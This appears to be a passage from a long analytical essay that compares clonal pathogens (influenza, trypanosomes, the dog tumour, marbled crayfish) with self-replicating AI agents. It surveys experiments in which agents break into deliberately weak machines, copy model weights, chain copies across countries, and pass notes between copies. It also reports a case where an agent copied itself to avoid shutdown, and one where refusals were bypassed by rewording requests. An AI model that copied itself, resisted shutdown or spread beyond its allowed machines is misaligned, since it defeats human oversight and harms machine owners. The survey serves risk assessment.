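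Influenza is difficult to control because it changes what the immune system recognises. Antibodies bind to antigens, which for a virus are mostly parts of its surface proteins. Biologists use the term antigenic variation for changes to these parts that let a pathogen escape existing antibodies. Influenza makes frequent copying errors, and a few of these alter its surface proteins enough for the virus to infect people who were immune to last year's version. Two strains that infect the same cell can also exchange whole genes, which occasionally produces a virus that hardly anyone is immune to. Experts choose vaccine strains for each hemisphere every year, months before the season begins, and sometimes the virus has changed by the time people receive the vaccine.

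An influenza lineage changes in response to a vaccine because the variants that happen to escape it leave more descendants, even though no individual virus responds. Trypanosomes, the parasites that cause African sleeping sickness, rely less on new mutations. Each trypanosome has a coat made of one protein, but its genome holds more than a thousand genes and gene fragments for alternative coats. As the immune system destroys cells with one coat, a few cells that have switched to another survive and multiply, so the descendants of a single cell can keep an infection going for months.

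This switching is random, so by the definitions used here the trypanosome is closer to a worm with a very long list of methods than to an agent that notices a failure. It still weakens one argument for optimism about such worms, that a defender who captures one copy can find every method it will try. Biologists have sequenced most of the trypanosome's coat genes and still have no vaccine, because there are too many coats to prepare for and the parasite can splice gene fragments together to make new ones.

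The measles virus mutates readily, but changes to the parts of its surface that matter most usually leave it unable to enter cells. Vaccines descended from a strain collected in 1954 still protect against every strain in circulation. Yet measles kills around 100,000 people a year, more than sixty years after the first vaccine.

In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so 92 to 94 percent of people must be immune before it declines. About the same share of machines must be immune before the replicator in the earlier worked example declines, if defenders clean 2 percent of machines a day. One dose of vaccine protects about 93 percent of those who get it, so giving everybody a single dose would barely be enough. But about five children in six receive a first dose, and fewer receive a second, while some 130 million births a year add people who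 have no lasting immunity. In isolated populations of less than a few hundred thousand people, such as those on islands, measles tends to die out by itself after an epidemic because too few babies are born to sustain it.

### A virus against many kinds of immunity

Some bacteria have an immune system, CRISPR-Cas, that works much like signature matching. It stores short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, and cuts any incoming DNA that matches one. A single mutation in the matching stretch can let a virus escape a spacer, so one might expect viruses to get past this defense fairly often.

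van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, found instead that a virus died out within five days in all six cultures of a bacterium with working CRISPR. In cultures where they had disabled the system, the virus lasted until they stopped the experiment after thirty days. They suspected that the bacteria did so well because different cells had stored different spacers.

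To test this, they collected 48 bacterial clones that were each immune to the original virus, most of them with different spacers. They grew the clones separately or in mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48, always alongside a competing strain that resisted the virus in another way, and added a billion virus particles to each culture. Among the 48 cultures with a single immune clone, the virus remained abundant in 44 and evolved a way past the clone's immunity within two days in 43. The virus persisted less often in mixtures with more clones, and it always died out rapidly in the mixtures of all 48. They found no such escape mutants in the mixtures of 24 or 48.

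Simple arithmetic helps explain the result. Suppose one virus in ten million has the mutation it needs to evade a particular spacer. Among a billion viruses, about a hundred will have it, and in a culture with one clone they can infect every cell. Only one virus in a hundred trillion would have the mutations to evade two spacers at once, so a billion viruses would almost certainly include none. In a mixture of 48 clones, a virus that evades only one clone's spacer dies in about 47 of every 48 immune cells it enters, so it has little chance to multiply and acquire a second mutation.

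Another explanation is that a large mixture is more likely to include an exceptionally good clone, since the virus never overcame five of the 48. This explains only part of the benefit, because van Houte and colleagues found that mixtures had a growth advantage of about 50 percent over the best clone they contained, measured in competition with the other resistant strain. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* describes simulations in which the virus was likely to die out when spacer diversity was above a threshold.

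The virus in these experiments could mutate, so it was not a fixed replicator. Its original form couldn't get past the immunity of any of the 48 clones, so a virus that couldn't mutate would presumably have died out in every culture, including those with a single clone. Varied defences helped because the virus could change somewhat. Defenders who can't be sure that a replicator is completely fixed would be sensible to have several unrelated ways of recognising it, even if one is enough to recognise every copy they have captured.

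The defences do have to be unrelated. When van Houte and colleagues gave the virus a gene that blocks the CRISPR system itself, the virus persisted whether the bacteria had one set of spacers or 48. It had the gene from the start, so it didn't need to adapt to benefit from it. A thousand signatures would similarly be useless if they all depended on one scanning program and the replicator arrived with a way to disable it.

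In *The effect of phage genetic diversity on bacterial resistance evolution*, Broniewski, Meaden and colleagues (2020) varied the virus instead. Bacteria readily evolved CRISPR immunity against a clonal virus and quickly wiped it out, but a smaller proportion evolved this immunity when the virus population was diverse. This is the most direct support here for the idea that identical attackers are easier to learn to recognise. However, the result comes from laboratory cultures, and Westra and Levin warn in *It is unclear how important CRISPR-Cas systems are for protecting natural populations* that nobody knows how much this kind of immunity matters in nature.

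### The dog tumour

Canine transmissible venereal tumour is a cancer that dogs catch from one another, usually while mating. The infectious agent is the cancer cell itself. Every tumour descends from the cells of one dog, which lived about 4,000 to 8,500 years ago according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, or about 11,000 years ago by an older estimate. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports that the cancer infects dogs in at least 90 countries.

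This lineage has survived for a long time even though dogs learn to fight it, so an unvarying population does not always lose to opponents that learn. The tumour cells at first display few of the surface molecules that would mark them as foreign, and *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* describes a period of one to three months in which the tumour grows and few of its cells die. After that it usually stops growing or shrinks, and it seldom kills a dog unless the animal is a puppy or has a weak immune system. Most tumours are gone within three to nine months.

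Immune systems eliminate the clone from most of the dogs it infects, but it survives because it often reaches another dog first. One dog's immunity doesn't protect the next, and new dogs are always being born. The mildness of the disease also helps the clone spread, since a dog that stays healthy can go on mating. Defenders of computers can share what they have learned, but many owners don't use a signature even when it exists, so their machines are effectively as unprotected as dogs that have never been exposed to the tumour.

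The lineage has changed somewhat. Its cells have 57 to 59 chromosomes, while a dog's have 78. They have also taken in new mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, from the dogs they infected. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* compared 449 tumours and found that this had happened at least five times. A lineage that reproduces without sex tends to accumulate harmful mutations because it can't easily shed them, and the new mitochondria may have made up for some of the damage. A program needs such repairs less, since it can check that a copied file matches the original exactly.

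It is less clear whether any of these changes helped the tumour evade immune systems. The meeting report *Fifth International Biannual Evolution and Ecology of Cancer Conference* summarises a talk in which Adrian Baez-Ortega of Cambridge presented evidence for neutral drift, meaning that mutations became common by chance and not because they were useful. If that is right, the tumour is fairly close to being a replicator that has survived for millennia without new adaptations. A cancer that passes between soft-shell clams is a weaker example. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam* estimates that it is more than 200 years old, but its genome keeps rearranging, which has probably helped it evolve as a parasite.

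### The marbled crayfish

The marbled crayfish was first noticed in the German aquarium trade in 1995. All marbled crayfish are female and produce offspring from unfertilised eggs, so a single pet released into a pond can start a population. *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* dates its arrival on the island to around 2005, and by 2008 it was widely known around the capital. It now occupies more than 100,000 square kilometres of Madagascar and has formed wild populations in several European countries.

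Few animal populations are more uniform than these. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation* compared the complete mitochondrial DNA of two laboratory populations with that of wild animals from Germany and Madagascar and found no differences. Whole-genome comparisons do show differences, though *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin* calls them very limited. *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* (Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues, 2021) reports that populations have begun to diverge.

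*Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* argues that selection among genes can't explain how the crayfish came to live in such different habitats, because there is almost no genetic variation to select from. It proposes that the animals adjust to local conditions through chemical marks on their DNA, which affect how active a gene is without changing its sequence. This is possible, but the argument works by elimination and leaves out a simpler explanation. The original crayfish may have tolerated a wide range of conditions, in which case its descendants wouldn't have needed to adjust much.

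People have also helped the animals spread by carrying them to new places and selling them as food. The record is only about thirty years long, and the Gros Michel banana was still doing well thirty years into the spread of Panama disease. The record shows that a clone can invade quickly, but not that it will last after local parasites and predators have had time to adapt to it.

### What a replicator could borrow from successful clones

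Some clones can respond to predators without any genetic change. Water fleas (*Daphnia*) can reproduce by cloning, and in some species the young grow spines or a helmet when they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. Their genetically identical sisters in clean water do not. This is a good analogy for a frozen-weight replicator, though it probably understates what such a replicator could do. The flea can respond only to dangers that its ancestors faced often enough for the response to evolve, while a language model that can reason about an error message may not have that limit.

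A fixed replicator by definition can't respond in this way, but it can have broad tolerance from the start. A designer might build it to run on many kinds of machine, just as the first marbled crayfish seems to have been suited to both German lakes and Malagasy rice fields. That would enlarge the pool of vulnerable machines without any copy having to change.

A clone can also do well as long as it has no enemy suited to attacking it. Gros Michel had no such enemy where the fungus hadn't yet arrived. The dog tumour has always faced resistance from its hosts, but each dog starts with no defence built up against it, and the disease is mild enough that there is little pressure to respond quickly. A replicator would be in a similar position if defenders hadn't noticed it or had decided it wasn't worth the trouble of stopping. Its lack of variation would then do it no harm, because nobody would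 be exploiting that weakness.

Defenders may also succeed without exploiting a population's uniformity. The dog tumour disappeared from Britain during the twentieth century, although nobody had a vaccine and the tumour cells were the same as elsewhere. The most likely reason is that dog-control laws left fewer strays to mate freely, so each infected dog passed the tumour to fewer than one other on average.

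## Experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves

Unlike bacteria and crayfish, an AI agent has to work out how to reproduce. It must find its own files, move many gigabytes of them to another machine and get them running there. At the end of 2024 some agents could already do this on a machine that researchers had opened to them, and by May 2026 some could break into a deliberately weak machine first. These results are good evidence about replication, but they are poor evidence about whether copies would survive, because none of the tests included a defender who noticed a copy and tried to remove it.

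### Copying to a machine the agent already controls

In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had replicated themselves, and described this as crossing a red line. In a larger study from March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each at making a working copy of themselves on a second machine. Each system combined a model with a simple scaffold that let it type commands and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. The researchers mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download, since an agent that relies on its developer's servers can't make an independent copy.

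The second machine was really a container, an isolated environment on a physical server, with only basic software installed. The system had to log in, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and start the agent program, with no instructions on how to do any of this. An attempt counted as a success only if both the model and the agent program answered queries afterwards.

Eleven of the 32 systems managed this. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion. But Air and colleagues cite a 70 percent rate from the same study for a model with 32 billion, so size can't be the only factor.

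Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded in ten attempts may have been capable of copying themselves. A system that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten about 6 percent of the time.

Critics of the first study pointed out that the agents had done little more than copy and run files, check port numbers, write simple scripts and look for errors. Ordinary programs have always been able to copy themselves to a machine they control. Pan and colleagues can partly answer this criticism, because the agents had to work out the procedure themselves. In most runs, a system first explored its surroundings to find out what it consisted of, then wrote a plan and revised it when a step failed. This shows a real ability to do an installation job without instructions. But the hard part for a worm is getting into a machine whose owner doesn't want it there, and the researchers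 had already given the agents access.

Pan and colleagues also tried harder versions of the task, and report successes in each. In one, the target lacked some of the necessary software, had a restricted network connection and didn't have enough disk space. In another, they instructed the agent to avoid being shut down. In a third, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to.

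### RepliBench and its separate tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, divided the problem into parts. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, covers four domains:

- obtaining weights, which means getting a model's files out of a protected environment;
- obtaining resources, either money or computing power;
- replicating onto new machines;
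- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

The researchers chose these domains by working backwards from a successful replication to the abilities it would require. They then divided the domains into 20 families of tasks. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud computing account, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie. A third comes close to the definition of a replicator, because the agent must deploy copies across a network and the copies must be able to do the same.

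AISI tested seven models on 20 families of tasks. In 15 of the families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that was true in 9 families. This standard is generous, since an agent that succeeds on only 7 percent of its attempts would meet it. It may suit tasks that an agent can retry without being noticed, but not tasks where a single failure would alert somebody.

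The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, often because they tried to draw the card with simple graphics code. They also struggled to get weights past realistic security and to set up agents that would keep running. Some failures had little to do with ability, such as when models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

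AISI designed RepliBench mainly to rule out that a model can replicate by itself. A model that can't do some of the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all separately might still fail when it has to do them in sequence.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. If an agent had a 60 percent chance of getting through each of the four domains, independently of the others, it would get through all four only about 13 percent of the time.

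AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to. These judgements are about models released up to October 2025 and are probably out of date for the strongest models released since.

AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This is consistent with the Fudan agent copying itself without instructions, because Pan and colleagues had built a situation in which a shutdown threatened the agent's goal and copying itself was a way to avoid the threat. Their finding shows that a model may copy itself in such a situation, but not that models generally tend to. Someone who launches a replicator on purpose doesn't need a model with that tendency, because they can tell it to copy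 itself.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the American research group Palisade Research, tested break-in and copying together. They gave an agent a single prompt that named a target machine and told it to break in, find login details and install a working copy of a model there. The target ran a web application with one planted flaw of a common type. The agent had to find the flaw itself and received no further help from people.

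Agents running on Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which the developers don't release, so they installed a model from Alibaba's Qwen family instead. Agents running on Qwen models copied themselves.

| Agent's model | Weights it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
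| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
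| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent came between models released nine months apart, and it is far too large to be chance, even with 36 runs each. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers linked it to improvements in both hacking and coding. Their step-by-step counts point mostly to coding. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and transferred the weights in all 35. The targets were so easy to break into that the experiment couldn't have shown much progress at breaking in, and the improvement it did show was in moving a very large model and getting it to run.

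The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124, so its success rate over all runs was about 7 percent, and GPT-5.4's was about 15 percent. Leaving refusals out makes sense for measuring ability, since rewording the request often got around them, and anyone can retrain an open model not to refuse. But refusals matter more in a chain of copies, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. In one set of runs at the third machine in a chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused 327 times out of 421.

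The 81 percent is the rate at which Opus installed a weaker model, not a copy of itself. That model would have to continue the spread at its own success rate, so Opus was more like the person who releases a worm than the worm itself. Only the Qwen results show self-replication, and the highest success rate among them is 33 percent, from a model that runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Air and colleagues treat the Opus result as an estimate of what open models will soon achieve, which is reasonable as long as open models keep following the leading ones.

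### From one copy to a chain

To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues saved a successful copy made by Qwen3.5-122B and set it to work on a new target with a different flaw. The success rate was 19 percent on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain would get through all three machines about once in a thousand tries. But a copy that fails can normally try again, so the low rates would slow the spread more than prevent it.

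They then ran a chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and left it alone. It broke into the American machine, installed itself and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy could still have continued.

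This model succeeded on the first target 33 percent of the time, and at that rate three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. A single completed chain therefore shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. The researchers had also given each copy's next target the same name, so no copy had to search for one. They suspect that searching would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, because a target must be reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable processor.

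### The simulator's 13,000 copies

Palisade also published a simulator that uses the measured success rates and copying times to project how the copies would spread, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours in the simulation.

A rough calculation gives almost the same number. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81 percent of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round, or by about 13,300 over 16 rounds.

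The large number is right only if every copy is as capable as Opus, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. If Opus kept installing them at its own 81 percent success rate and they copied themselves at Qwen3.5-122B's 19 percent, there would be about 65 copies after twelve hours. Reaching the large number would require a model as good as Opus 4.6 that can copy its own weights onto machines that can run it.

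The assumption about targets matters just as much. Growth to 13,000 copies in twelve hours means doubling about every 53 minutes, not much slower than Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes. Another twelve hours at that rate would produce about 170 million copies, almost certainly more than there are machines able to run them. If each copy needed a whole day to find and take over its next machine, a single copy would grow to fewer than two in twelve hours. The researchers call the simulator's result an upper limit.

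### Planted flaws and very large files

Security experts outside Palisade mostly accepted the experiment was new but doubted it would work on a real network. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even moderate monitoring would make the outcome much less frightening. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calling the agent "a worm with a planner attached". Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, also notes that real networks often have security monitoring and tools to block attacks.

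Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewall for the web application, no limit on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. Each application also contained login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need several more steps. The experiment did not measure how much these differences would lower the success rate. But the copying steps come after the break-in, so a better attacker could use them unchanged.

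O'Reilly also objected that sending files as large as 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine would attract attention. Hintze likewise expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes, which would take at least 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

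This objection is strongest for an ordinary office network, which has few machines that could run the model anyway. The suitable processors are in data centres that do AI work, where, as Air and colleagues point out, people move large models around all the time. A large transfer might not stand out there. The objection also weakens as models get smaller, and it would hardly apply to the household-device worms that Anthropic's researchers warned about in October 2026.

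### Replication without an opponent

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that we are rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His group's experiment provides little evidence that copies would survive attempts to shut them down. The researchers shut the copies down at once when they ended the test, and nobody had tried to before then.

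The earlier tests have the same gap. The Fudan agents sometimes had to avoid a shutdown, but nobody searched for the copies they had made. RepliBench puts security measures around the weights and tests persistence, but its tasks are separate exercises in which nobody is looking for the agent. These experiments help estimate the infection rate (β) in the epidemic equations, but not the cleaning rate (γ) or the patching rate (μ).

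Air and colleagues argue that copies would appear faster than people could respond, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If each copy made 0.81 new ones every 45 minutes, as in the simulator, defenders would have to remove the average copy in under an hour to shrink the population, which would be very difficult by hand. But the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, many by people who tried to stay hidden, and may not apply to an agent that moves a hundred gigabytes and then keeps a graphics processor busy.

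*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of replication under the threat of termination, the closest any of these experiments comes to including an opponent. An automated process periodically shuts down some of the agent's running services to free up resources, and the researchers examine whether the agent responds by replicating. These shutdowns resemble a crude cleaning rate, but unlike a human defender, the process does not investigate how the copies got there, look for a signature or close the way in.

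The tests had no defenders, which also limits what they can show about adaptation. Palisade's agents worked out how to exploit each flaw by themselves, but an ordinary worm with built-in methods for the same three flaws could have got into the same three machines with much smaller files. The agents' ability to find new methods would give them an advantage only after someone had blocked the old ones.

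## Experiments on whether identical AI copies still change tactics

A replicator whose weights never change can still behave differently on every machine it reaches. In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and at Anthropic both observed this in test networks that nobody was defending. The experiments are therefore good evidence that identical copies can cope with unfamiliar machines, but weak evidence about what the copies would do once people began to patch and clean machines and filter traffic.

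### A week on 33 machines

In June 2026 Guan and colleagues described a worm built around an openly available model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They released it on an isolated virtual network of 33 Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, where they had planted common real-world weaknesses. In each of 15 runs, the worm operated for seven days without human help.

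In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure matches the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, so its numbers doubled roughly every thirty hours, far more slowly than Code Red's.

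A map of one run shows the worm reaching more than two dozen machines, each through a different weakness, from reused passwords to bugs in web servers and printing software. Some of this variety came from the researchers, who had given different machines different weaknesses. A worm with only one method would therefore have stopped almost at once.

The worm found no previously unknown flaws, but three of the flaws it used became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. It exploited them by reading the published advisories while it was running. The weights could not have contained that knowledge, so a replicator with frozen weights is not limited to what it learned in training.

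The earlier result that an infection always dies out in a closed pool does not hold for a worm that can look up new flaws, even if no copy ever responds to a defender. Each newly published flaw makes more machines vulnerable to the worm, which has the same effect in the equations as new machines arriving. A fixed replicator gets new targets only when people connect more devices with the old flaw. A worm that can look up new flaws also gets them whenever somebody publishes an advisory and owners are slow to install the patch.

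Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, his newsletter on AI research, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37 percent, and the rates for its three stages at about 80, 53 and 88 percent. If every attempt had an independent 37 percent chance, five attempts per machine would get into 90 percent of machines. The worm had a week and many copies, yet nearly 13 machines in an average run never received a copy. A longer run might have reached a few more, but some machines were probably hard for all the copies. Copies that share their weights may well get stuck in the same places, and the earlier escape formula left out this correlation.

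### Why the same weights produced different attacks

The weights of a language model determine how it continues a text, and the text was different on every machine. The worm first collected information about its target, so the model proposed one command after reading a description of an old web server and another after reading a description of a printer. Error messages from failed commands also changed what it proposed. Even a model that always picked its most probable word would vary its attacks this way. Random word choice adds some variety, but the copies changed tactics mainly because they were reading different text.

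Small models are bad at changing tactics without help. Guan and colleagues report that they repeat attacks that have already failed, forget passwords they found earlier once these drop out of the context window, and lack detailed knowledge of specialised techniques. The scaffold made up for much of this by managing the worm's memory and supplying technical information when the model needed it. Earlier studies had concluded that models of this size were too weak to be dangerous replicators. Guan's group suspects that the models lacked information but already made good enough decisions. If so, a test of a bare model is weak evidence of whether a replicator built on it can adapt, because the same model might repeat a failed attack with one scaffold but look for another way in with a better one.

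Part of the worm was still fixed. Clark points out that it used ready-made helper tools to copy itself, so the copies reasoned about how to get into a machine but followed a set routine to install themselves.

Nobody patched, filtered or cleaned anything during a run, and every machine could reach every other, which is the worst layout for a defender. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. They found that its behaviour was consistent enough to recognise, so a worm can have a signature even if it varies its attacks.

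### Television boxes and a very large helper

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a warning about household devices. According to the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, a replicator on such devices must complete five steps: find a target, gain the right to run code on it, transfer the weights and supporting software, start the model, and repeat the process from the new device.

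The team tested the fourth step on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, set up an inference server on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, small Nvidia boards, ordinary servers and one of Google's AI chips. The weights were the same each time, and the model had to work out a suitable installation for each type.

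Michael Bailey, who has studied internet worms at Georgia Tech and elsewhere since the early 2000s, is not very impressed. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he points out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device. A person had to adapt it to each new type of chip, at least by recompiling it, and he agrees that it would be new for an AI to do this. But he doesn't think Anthropic showed it "in a compelling way", and he expects AI to change who builds botnets more than what botnets can do. That fairly describes the hardware test, but it is less obviously true of the Toronto worm, since no human operator could invent a separate attack for every machine in a large outbreak.

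Another test covered the whole sequence on eight emulated Android devices. The researchers made the break-in trivial by leaving open a debugging port that required no password. GLM-5.2, an openly available model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that stronger models also completed the sequence. The smaller open models could complete it only when GLM-5.2 directed them. When they could instead ask a larger model for help, they did not use it well.

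GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device, much as Claude Opus installed a Qwen model in the tests by Air and colleagues. It did not copy itself, because it takes up more than a terabyte and the better television boxes in the study had 4 gigabytes of memory. The Llama copies could not have continued the spread by themselves, so the system was not a replicator in the sense used here.

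Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Anthropic's concession that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The company also calls the eight-device results an upper bound because the port was open. That shortcut is more realistic than it sounds, though. According to volny.centrum.cz, some cheap boxes ship with that port open, and the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet that peaked at more than two million devices, exploited it.

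Only models too large for the devices can therefore complete the sequence. Anthropic expects this to change soon. It projects that models of about 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary level by the end of 2026, based on the past rate of improvement in general ability. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Both dates refer to when models of that size could complete the sequence, but they would still be far too big for one television box.

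### How large and how fast a fleet of boxes could grow

The Frontier Red Team got around the memory limit by splitting Google's Gemma 4 26B across 15 connected devices costing about $55 each. The model generated 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a thousand tokens of reasoning about an error message would take 43 minutes.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimates that setting up the model on a new host would take 71 to 150 hours at this speed, or 28 to 51 hours for the smaller Qwen model. A fleet the size of Kimwolf, with two million infected machines, could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, one for every 15 devices. Together they would provide only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 processors.

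Zak Killian adds in the article that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at 28 hours each. That total makes the growth sound slower than it would be, because the number of agents would also grow. If every copy of Gemma set up another every 71 hours and none failed, one copy would become 133,000 after about 17 doublings, or 50 days. At 150 hours per doubling, it would take about 106 days. Both figures leave out the time needed to find and break into the devices.

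They also leave out losses, which matter a lot when a copy needs 15 boxes. Suppose owners switch off or replace 1 percent of the boxes each day, and each group of 15 stops working when it loses one. About 14 percent of the groups would then fail every day. Copies that take 71 hours to reproduce would double about every eight days instead of every three, and those that take 150 hours would die out. A replicator that could repair its groups would do better, but repairs also take time, and this one thinks slowly.

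Bailey objects to calling this self-replication partly because the model is divided, which he doesn't consider the full propagation of a worm. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely put a small tool on each device and direct it from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm's partial copies already worked somewhat like that.

### Notes from one copy to the next

Anthropic's clearest evidence of adaptation comes from an experiment in which copies of the 9-billion-parameter model passed notes to their successors. The share of successful set-ups rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, according to volny.centrum.cz. The weights did not change, so the improvement came from what earlier copies had written about their failures.

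Such a gain would compound over many generations. If each copy makes one attempt per round and 45 percent succeed, a single copy needs about 25 rounds to become 10,000, compared with about 15 rounds if 84 percent succeed. With rounds of 28 hours, the best notes would save almost twelve days.

Inherited notes also make the copies differ from one another. Two lineages that encounter different devices will write different notes, and the lineage with more useful notes will leave more descendants. Natural selection requires only inheritance, variation and differences in success, so a population could evolve through its notes even if every copy of the weights were exact. Nobody has yet shown this happening over many generations.

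The essay *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents whose identity lies in a few text files. Such agents could spread without copying any model's weights, and might run on whichever model was available. Variation would arise in their instructions and memory.

According to Engadget, Bailey believes that ordinary worms can change both their signature and their behaviour, and that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to do the same. He is right that the weights are a large file that stays the same in every copy unless somebody alters it. His claim about behaviour is harder to accept, because the Toronto worm varied its attacks without retraining, and Anthropic's copies improved their installations using only notes.

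### Models that stopped mutating

Weights could in principle also change through mutation and selection, without any reasoning. In November 2026, Hintze tested this with language models small enough to rebuild or copy thousands of times, and tried one other method of reproduction on a small but real pre-trained model.

| Way of reproducing | Where variation comes from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
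| Copy the weight file | nowhere | exact copies, which can't evolve |
| Write a program that trains the offspring | errors in writing out the program | selection made copying more accurate |
| Copy the weights with random changes | the random changes | populations died out, stopped mutating, or improved a little and stalled |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | errors in writing out the program | the program survived almost intact, the knowledge only in part |
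| Copy the weights, then train the copy further | changes to the training text | not tested |

The experiment in the table's third row is the most relevant to a replicator that carries its weights with it. Each organism was a model with 10,761 weights. When prompted, it wrote a program that copied those weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the model's child. The program also contained rules for playing a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Models with better rules left more children. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations.

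None of the populations came close to mastering the game. A random change was far more likely to break the copying program than to improve the play, so damage built up, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve populations at that rate survived because a mutation in each disabled the line of the program that introduced mutations, making every later child an exact copy of its parent. Selection favored this lineage because its children inherited no new damage. Once the lineage had taken over, the population no longer mutated and could not evolve.

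Hintze then gave every exact copy a fitness of zero and ran another 80 populations. All of them died out despite random mutation. Of the experiments in these studies, this one most closely resembles a defender removing identical copies on sight. At the lowest mutation rate, a child had on average only 0.03 changed weights, so about 97 percent of children were exact copies and left no descendants. At the highest rate, about two-thirds of the children differed from their parents, but too many of the changes were harmful.

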